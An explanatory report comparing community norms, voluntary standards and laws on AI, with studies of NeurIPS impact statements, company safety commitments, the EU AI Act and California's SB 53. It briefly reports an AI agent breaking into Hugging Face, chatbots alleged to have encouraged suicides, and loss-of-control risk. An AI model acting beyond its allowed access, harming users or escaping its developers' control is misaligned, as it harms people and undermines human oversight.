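# Should community norms, ethical standards and laws on AI be aligned, or should each handle different risks?

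## What are community norms, ethical standards and laws, and what would it mean to align them?

Community norms, ethical standards and laws all govern artificial intelligence (AI). Community norms are practices, such as testing a model before releasing it, that researchers and companies hold one another to without any formal rule. Standards bodies, international organisations and the companies themselves publish voluntary ethical and technical standards. Governments pass laws, which regulators and courts enforce. All three have grown quickly in the past decade, and they often cover the same subjects.

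A company that offers an image generator in Europe in December 2026 faces community norms, ethical standards and laws at once. Since 2 August, European Union (EU) law has required it to put machine-readable marks in its pictures, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) must label it. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to do this marking and labelling, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Other developers will expect the company to have let outsiders try to misuse the generator before launch. People who write and study these rules disagree about whether they should match or whether each kind should handle the risks it suits best.

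### The three levels

Community norms, ethical standards and laws are three levels of rules that differ in who makes them, whom they bind, what happens to someone who breaks them and how they change.

A community norm is a practice that a group expects of its members and enforces through reputation, access or exclusion. Nobody enacts a norm. It spreads when respected members adopt it and others copy them, and it influences only people who care about their standing in the group. One example in AI is staged release, where a developer publishes a model in steps. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions over the next nine months while it monitored how people used them. A developer that publishes a powerful model all at once may face criticism from other researchers or lose collaborators,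 but it isn't fined. A norm changes when enough people stop following it and nobody objects. Because no vote or date marks the change, outsiders may find it hard to tell what the current norm is.

A standard is a written rule that people adopt voluntarily. The best-known ethical standard for AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations for governments. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions and universities did the preparatory work over four meetings, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes the recommendation as a political commitment, which has no legal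 force but which OECD members expect one another to do their best to carry out. A government that ignores it risks, at most, an unfavourable mention in an OECD committee's regular reports on implementation. The OECD's Council can amend the text, and has updated the definition of an AI system in 2023 and added in 2024, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

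Technical standards have a stronger sanction, because an organisation that fails an audit goes without a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies publish jointly, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and an auditor can check whether it does. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, promotes the certificate as a signal to customers, regulators and partners. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, separates standards that prescribe procedures from standards that set a result a system must reach, and places ISO/IEC 42001 among those for organisational processes. A certificate is therefore evidence about a company's procedures, not about how any particular model behaves.

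A law is a rule made by a public authority and enforceable by courts or regulators. It binds people whether or not they agree to it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers public bodies and companies, inside or outside the EU, that sell or use AI systems there. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists exemptions for military systems and for research done before a product reaches the market. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first demands in late August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the recipients were companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Fines under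 the Act run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, and up to €35 million or 7% for banned uses of AI. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

Changing a law generally requires a legislature to act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the vote the following June, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) became law in July. The process took eight months, which is quick for legislation. The regulation postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028. It also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.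 The Commission can change some details without going through Parliament in this way, such as the amount of training computation above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm.

Lawyers also distinguish between hard law, which is binding, and soft law, which consists of written commitments meant to guide conduct but not enforced by courts. This distinction cuts across these levels. The OECD principles are soft law and the AI Act is hard law, while an unwritten norm is neither. The term soft law comes from international relations, where states often sign a declaration because they cannot agree on a treaty. Schiff notes that a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once a law refers to it, so the boundary between soft and hard law can shift.

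Company policies such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and Google's AI Principles are standards, because they are written and voluntary. So are the safety frameworks in which frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) publish how they assess and limit severe risks. Many of these policies began as norms, since developers were already probing models for misuse and releasing them in stages before anyone wrote the practice down. Company policies are unusual standards because the same company writes the rules, follows them, judges its own compliance and can change them without outside approval. That makes them weak in principle, but they may shape a particular model more than any other rules do, because the staff who build it work under them every day.

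### What "aligned" could mean

AI researchers already use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be aligned or misaligned in this sense whether or not the laws that apply to it are consistent with one another. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses "legal alignment" to mean designing AI systems that themselves follow the law, such as a trading system that does not deal on inside information or a coding agent that does not break into other people's computers. Because that term describes how a machine relates to rules, "consistency" is a less confusing word for how community norms, ethical standards and laws relate to one another.

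Rules can be consistent to three degrees. They are compatible if nobody has to break one to obey another, and linked if one refers to another and borrows its content. They can also be identical. To illustrate, suppose everyone agrees that before releasing a new model, a developer should test it for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

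| | Community norm | Standard | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Researchers expect a developer to give outside experts a few weeks with the model | A standards body publishes twelve tests, six of them on hacking and six on biology | A statute forbids the release of any model that the developer has not tested for help with biological weapons |
| Linked | Researchers expect a developer to publish its results on the twelve tests | The document lists the twelve tests and takes its pass mark from the statute | The statute requires testing and presumes that a developer who follows the standard complies |
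| Identical | Run the twelve tests before release and hold back a model that fails | Run the twelve tests before release and hold back a model that fails | Run the twelve tests before release and hold back a model that fails |

Under the compatible rules, a developer could run the biology tests, skip the hacking tests and still comply with the law. The rules don't conflict, but they leave a gap in coverage. A supporter of this arrangement would reply that the gap is deliberate, because the statute deals with the gravest danger and leaves the rest to people who can adjust faster. The rules would conflict if, for instance, a statute made test results secret while researchers expected developers to publish them.

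Linking a law to a standard lets the law cover details that no legislator wrote. When the standards body adds a thirteenth test, the developer's legal position changes even though no parliament has voted. The AI Act works this way through harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the EU has cited one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A late standard can delay the law too. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk systems, which was a main reason why the EU then postponed the legal requirements. A law can also refer directly to engineering practice, without a written standard. The 2026 regulation treats a developer's safeguards against non-consensual sexual images as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so ordinary good practice becomes part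 of the legal test.

The invented rule has a real counterpart in the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and to document attempts to make it misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, offers one way to show compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by the end of July 2026 and that Meta had not. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show its compliance another way.

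Breaking the same rule has different consequences depending on whether it is a norm, a standard or a law. A developer who skips a test loses colleagues' respect under the norm, a certificate under the standard and money under the law. If all three are worded identically, none can be stricter than the others or be used to try out a better test first. Every correction then has to be made by a legislature, a committee and informal consensus, which move at different speeds, so the rules differ until the slowest has finished.

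Interoperability, an engineering term for the capacity of different systems to work together, lies between these extremes. In *Governing AI With Intelligence* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024), the legal scholar Urs Gasser recommends it as a principle for AI rules. For example, countries could share tools for assessing risk while keeping their own laws.

### Level and scale

Gasser's proposal concerns different countries as much as different kinds of rule, and the two are easy to confuse. This report uses "level" for the kind of rule and "scale" for the territory it covers. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser also keeps the two apart but, like much of the literature, uses "levels" for the range from local to global.

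Laws, standards and norms each exist at several scales. Some American cities have banned the use of facial recognition, the AI Act covers the whole EU, and the Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights. India has a national standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 is international. A norm may hold within one laboratory or throughout a research field. A country can therefore have laws, standards and norms that fit together but conflict with its neighbour's, and two countries can pass the same statute while their researchers have different norms. Gasser describes the result as polycentric governance, a term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom for an arrangement in which several centres make decisions on overlapping matters and none has final authority over all of them.

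### One set of rules or a division of labour

The rules have to deal with two groups of risk. Near-term misuse is harm that people do with AI, through deepfakes, fraud or cyberattacks. Long-term technical safety concerns the possibility of loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Some events fit both groups. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and experts told Soares's publication that the break-in illustrated both dangers.

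Advocates of a single coherent set of rules point to failures they see when each profession works alone. In *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, gives the example of a self-driving car crash. He argues that negligence law often cannot settle whether the manufacturer, the developer or the operator is responsible, because legislation has not kept up with technical standards. In his view, law mostly arrives after the harm, and voluntary governance comes earlier but lacks force, so each has to be designed with the other in mind.

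Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, turn the same idea into a sequence of steps. For fairness, a law requires that AI systems be fair, a standard defines what fairness involves, a procedure sets out how to assess it, tools measure it and a certificate confirms the result. Setting out the steps shows which are missing. For the reporting of AI accidents, they found that most countries had no legal duty, no agreed categories and no certification. Schiff, after analysing more than 500 AI standards, concludes that overlapping demands also burden the organisations that must comply, leaving them unable to choose among the demands or pushing them to comply only superficially.

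Marwala grants that neither law nor governance can replace the other, and the case for a division of labour starts from that point. A law works best when the offence can be defined and the authorities can identify the offender. A sexual deepfake fits that description better than a laboratory's decision about an experiment that nobody has run before. The AI Act does not cover research before release, and a norm or a company's own policy may be the only rule with any force there.

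Separate levels can correct one another. An ethical code that only repeats the statute gives nobody grounds for calling the statute wrong, and a mistake that all three levels share is harder to notice. Schiff wants more harmonising, but he also gives one of the better arguments for keeping the levels separate. When legislators leave the details to standards bodies, responsibility passes from people who answer to the public to opaque committees that industry sometimes captures. Gasser points out that nobody has much evidence yet about which rules for AI produce which results, so he wants rules that leave room to experiment and are easy to revise. This also favours separate levels, because comparing several different rules on the same risk would be one way to get that evidence.

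## What has each level been able to change on its own?

Researchers have studied several norms, codes, promises and laws on AI one at a time. Most of these studies counted what people wrote or published, and very few observed what people did, which limits what their figures can prove.

### Conference rules

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried to make thinking about harm a routine part of publishing. It required every paper to discuss the "broader impact" of the work, good and bad, and let reviewers refer worrying papers to a team of ethics experts. The rule was written down like a standard, but its sanction was like that of a community norm, since researchers who ignored it risked exclusion from a conference that matters to their careers.

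Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors could declare that the requirement did not apply to their work, and 10% did. The share was about 25% in theory and 1% in research on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at more than 4,300 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Words akin to "positive" appeared 4.6 times in an average statement and words akin to "negative" 3.6 times, and words for strengths were twice as common as words for limitations. Word counts are a crude measure of candour, but one would expect this emphasis on the positive from authors trying to get past a reviewer.

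Some authors took the task seriously. Three quarters of the theorists wrote something, although the organisers had told them they could skip it. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements closely and found authors discussing privacy, jobs and the environment, sometimes with proposals for reducing the harm. They also noted that the organisers had published little about papers rejected on ethical grounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether a statement ever led to a rejection. Neither study compared NeurIPS with a similar conference that had no such rule, or checked whether anyone changed a project after writing about its dangers.

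The requirement lasted one year. In 2021 the new organisers replaced it with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impact. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) no longer asks for a separate impact section but still expects authors to consider possible negative effects, and it rejects papers without the checklist before review. The conference has also adopted a code of ethics that bars research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Organisers can revoke the publication of a paper that breaks the code and give the offenders' names to other conferences.

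The practice spread even though the original rule did not last. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) expected NeurIPS to influence the field beyond its own annual meeting. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for research on language and computing, now uses a checklist taken largely from the 2021 NeurIPS version. This is an achievement for a rule with no legal force, but the checklist reaches only people who want to publish, so a company that keeps its research secret never has to fill it in.

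### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and presents it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it influences such decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to eleven dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions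 tests, and another resembled the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo.

The code made no statistically significant difference to answers on any of the eleven dilemmas. In the Waymo dilemma, 5 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have copied the data to a personal drive, against 6 of the 56 who had not. The result held when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the code.

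The null result rules out a large effect, but with about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a general exhortation. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from how they would act with a deadline and a manager. Among earlier experiments in other fields, McNamara and colleagues list six that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present and two that found no effect.

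In the study's most suggestive finding, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the cheating software, while some of those who did not mention it were willing to. The researchers did not assign students to know about the scandal, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Still, remembering a case that had consequences may teach students more than a list of principles does.

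The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt offered an explanation for such weak effects in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many AI codes resemble the principles of medical ethics, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding harm. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks. First, doctors share the aim of improving patients' health and owe patients a duty, whereas developers work for companies whose interests may differ from those of users. Second, medicine has a long professional tradition that defines good conduct. Third, it has tested ways of turning principles into decisions about patients' care. Fourth, doctors who behave badly can lose the right to practise, but software developers cannot. In his view, agreement on words like "fairness" hides disagreement about what fairness requires, and companies can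 sign up to a code without settling it. Mittelstadt suggested, among other things, licensing the developers of high-risk systems as professionals.

Elizabeth Seger gave the best reply in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She conceded that principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules, but argued that they are valuable because they influence a field's culture and can change what people regard as their responsibility. The experiment on the ACM code could not detect such a change, because its participants read a text alone for a few minutes. The history of medicine gives Seger some support, since American doctors adopted a national code in 1847, decades before most states had effective licensing. But her argument also partly supports Mittelstadt's, because a code that works by changing a culture depends on the community norms that grow around it, and those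 may take a generation to develop.

In the worst case, which critics call "ethics washing", an organisation publishes principles to look responsible, or to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary, and carries on as before. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which he had helped to write, complaining that the drafting group had dropped its list of forbidden uses. Outsiders can rarely prove the motive, but they can check whether conduct changed by comparing what companies promised with what they did.

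### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises included letting outsiders test their models, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and marking AI-generated images and sound. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all 16 companies. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

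The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Companies earned points only for evidence they had published themselves by the end of 2024, so the scores are hard to read as a measure of conduct. A firm that guards its weights well but doesn't publish how, perhaps for good reasons, scores zero. Scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them passed automatically because they made no image or sound generators. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

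Even a perfect score would not show that the promise had caused the behaviour. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, while those that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no way of monitoring the results, so nobody recorded what each company was doing before it signed.

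At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the British and South Korean governments a promise that was easier to check, that each would publish a safety framework by February 2025. After the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded them in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten had not met every part of the promise, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That is more than at the deadline, and it shows that a specific promise with a deadline can produce documents. Two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, had still not published a framework by the summer of 2026.

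The documents commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot show that it broke a commitment. Some measure risk relative to competitors, so all the companies could lower their standards together without breaching their policies. The comparison with other industries is severe, because nuclear engineers had decades to develop their methods and AI developers have had a few years. A fairer benchmark may be the strongest commitments among the twelve, which would score 51% if combined in one framework.

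The broadest assessment is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

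| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The index measures conduct more directly than the White House study does, because one of its six areas includes results from outside tests of how the models behave. But most of its evidence is still what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot verify their claims and has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and answering is itself one of the 37 headings. Another heading is whether a company has endorsed an open letter, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company that disagrees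 with the letter is marked down for a political opinion.

The index also shows that asking whether a company has implemented its framework can be misleading. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as in progress. Yet the experts gave Meta's framework a C-, lower than OpenAI's C+ or Google DeepMind's C. Both judgements can be right, because a company can finish implementing an undemanding policy sooner than a demanding one.

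The most telling evidence concerns promises that are hard to keep. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause voluntarily if their models approached a danger threshold, as Anthropic did when it revised its scaling policy. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also moved away from earlier bans on military uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The companies can answer that if one careful developer pauses, a less careful one will take the lead. This is a serious argument, but it implies that voluntary commitments are not enough on their own.

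Companies did publish policies, run tests and allow some outside inspection, and a few did much more than others, so the charge of ethics washing is too simple. Companies kept their commitments best where doing so cost little or was good for business. For example, every company in the White House study reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them.

### Laws

Laws can bind companies that have not signed voluntary commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but the AI Act applies to both if they offer their models in Europe. Laws can also impose duties that companies have not chosen. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California's law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent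 death or serious injury. New York's law sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours.

The sanctions vary widely. The EU's fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover and would hurt any firm. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and the law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised at least a year without fines. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the act the first comprehensive national framework for AI and finds that it faces implementation problems.

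Laws have broad reach but are slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the steps since then have taken years.

| Step in the EU AI Act | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
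| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Main requirements for high-risk systems apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 years 7 months or more |

The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The slowness helped here, because a faster parliament would have passed a law that missed the most important systems. Part of the later delay came from waiting for technical standards.

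A government can act much faster when it doesn't need a new law. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports to order the model's suspension, citing national security. Courts can also act without a new statute. Families in the United States have sued OpenAI and Google under existing law, alleging that chatbots encouraged their relatives' suicides. But an export order avoids the public debate that a new statute goes through, and a lawsuit starts after somebody has been hurt.

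Whether the AI Act has made models safer is not yet known. Mistral, the only European company in the AI Safety Index, came last, but its ranking can't be used to judge the Act because the index's evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. There is some sign in the index that regulation has had an effect, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The reviewers still found that these documents sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits, so the law may so far have done more to lengthen them than to make them stricter.

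### The levels compared

Community norms and ethical standards quickly change the behavior of people who already agree with them, but have less effect on people who don't. Laws work more slowly, but they also bind people who disagree.

| | Community norms | Standards | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, if a respected conference or company goes first | Weeks for a company policy; twelve firms had published a safety framework 19 months after the Seoul summit | Years for a new statute; days under existing powers |
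| Expertise | Strong on technical matters, weaker on social effects, where NeurIPS authors asked for guidance | Strong, but often supplied by the companies that the standard covers | Mostly borrowed from advisers, regulators and standards bodies |
| Reach over outsiders | Only people who want to publish or keep their standing | Only those who sign up | Everyone active in the territory, willing or not |
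| Sanction | Rejected papers, lost reputation | Lost certificates, bad grades from watchdogs | Fines, orders to correct or withdraw a product, damages |
| Legitimacy | Acceptance by peers, who are unevenly spread: 67% of NeurIPS 2020 papers had a North American affiliation and three papers had an African one | Agreement of those who sign; for a company policy, the company alone | Elected legislatures and public procedure |
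| Ease of revision | High: NeurIPS changed its rule after one year | High, including for companies that want to weaken a promise | Low: a quick amendment to the AI Act took eight months |

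## How did companies' safety policies become law?

Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to combine the speed of company safety policies, which can be written in weeks, with the power of law to bind companies that would never write a policy. They require frontier developers to have a safety framework, and in California a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. The central rule in these laws began as one company's policy: a developer should decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for them, and have protections ready before a model acquires them.

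### From one company to a statute

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with help from the evaluation group now called METR. The company modeled the policy's graded safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain protections, and Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without the protections its level required. The company hoped others would copy the approach. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) still writes that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

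OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, and in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised governments that they would adopt such policies. At that point the rule was still a standard, not a law, and the only penalty for breaking it was a bad grade from a watchdog.

California's first attempt at a law, the 2024 bill SB 1047, went well beyond what companies were doing. It would have placed duties on developers, on the operators of the computing clusters they use and on auditors. It would also have required a way to shut a dangerous model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed the report in a much narrower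 bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

California legislators openly drew on what companies were already doing. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill, writing that the requirements would formalize what it and many competitors already did. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), listed two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents, and three more that would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

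### How SB 53 makes a policy binding

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have further duties.

1. The company writes a safety framework covering ten topics. It must explain, for example, how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it guards its model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.
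2. It publishes the framework on its website. It may black out trade secrets or security details if it describes what kind of information it has removed and why.
3. It follows the framework. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of any part that outsiders played in them. Every three months or so, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.
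4. If the company breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring that lawsuit, but employees who work on these risks can report violations, and the law protects them from retaliation.
5. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and may change it.

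This procedure does not specify what a company's policy should contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

Suppose one developer promises in its safety framework that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release. SB 53 didn't require that promise, but the developer breaks the law if it releases a model after one week. A competitor that wrote only that it "may consider" outside testing can release a model after one day without breaking the law. Companies that promise more therefore take on more legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise writing as little as possible. Many companies' frameworks were already full of phrases like "may consider" before any law enforced those frameworks.

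New York and Illinois have since passed versions of the same law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, describes it as close to the California law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement for more detailed frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, goes further than the other two laws because it requires developers to have an outside evaluator check their work and gives the evaluator legal duties too.

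### The European route

The EU, by contrast, began with broad legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the 2025 code of practice supplies it.

A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, must show compliance by "alternative adequate means", which can be more work than following the code. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission expects such a company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

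In California, each company writes its own promises. In Europe, signatories also write their own safety frameworks, but those frameworks have to meet the aims of a code that independent experts wrote and signatories can't edit. For example, the code calls for developers to bring in independent evaluators for a new model and recommends giving them at least twenty working days with it. California only requires large developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved in testing.

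Even the European rule lets a developer skip outside evaluators if the new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it can't find anyone qualified. Companies complained during the drafting that outside evaluation went beyond what the Act requires. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group drafting the code's rules on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

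### Nine frameworks compared

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most thorough comparison of these rules. It compares nine texts and follows developments up to June 2026. Six are state bills: the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills still under discussion in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic proposed in 2025. Caroli and Mehta chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' policies because Anthropic had written it for legislators while the states were debating their bills.

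All nine texts require or ask developers to have a safety framework, publish it, assess how dangerous their models are and take measures to reduce the danger. All except Anthropic's proposal also cover security, such as protecting model weights from theft, and all except RAISE and the Seoul commitments protect whistleblowers.

The agreement is real but narrower than the number nine makes it look. Several of the state bills borrow from one another, and one company's proposal represents the whole industry. Caroli and Mehta also compared wording, so their work can show that legislators ask for the same documents, but not that companies behave the same way after writing them.

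The texts differ in which models and harms they cover, and the EU and the American states differ most. California is a fair example of the American approach.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | At least 10^25 operations, or any model the AI Office designates | More than 10^26 operations, with full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; loss of control |
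| Harm | Includes death or serious harm to one person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Outside evaluation | Expected for new models, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it was used |
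| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

These details determine how many models a law covers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations (two from xAI and one from OpenAI) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models as California's. Both totals are probably higher, since companies rarely publish how much computation they use. Anthropic, for instance, made none of the three models but has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

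Caroli and Mehta's comparison of harms somewhat exaggerates the difference between American and European rules. It sets the American definition of a catastrophe beside the European definition of a serious incident, which serves a different purpose. SB 53 has a separate, lower threshold for incidents that a developer must report. For example, a developer must tell the state if it loses control of a model and one person is injured as a result, though this falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. But the EU still covers several harms that no American bill mentions, such as large-scale manipulation.

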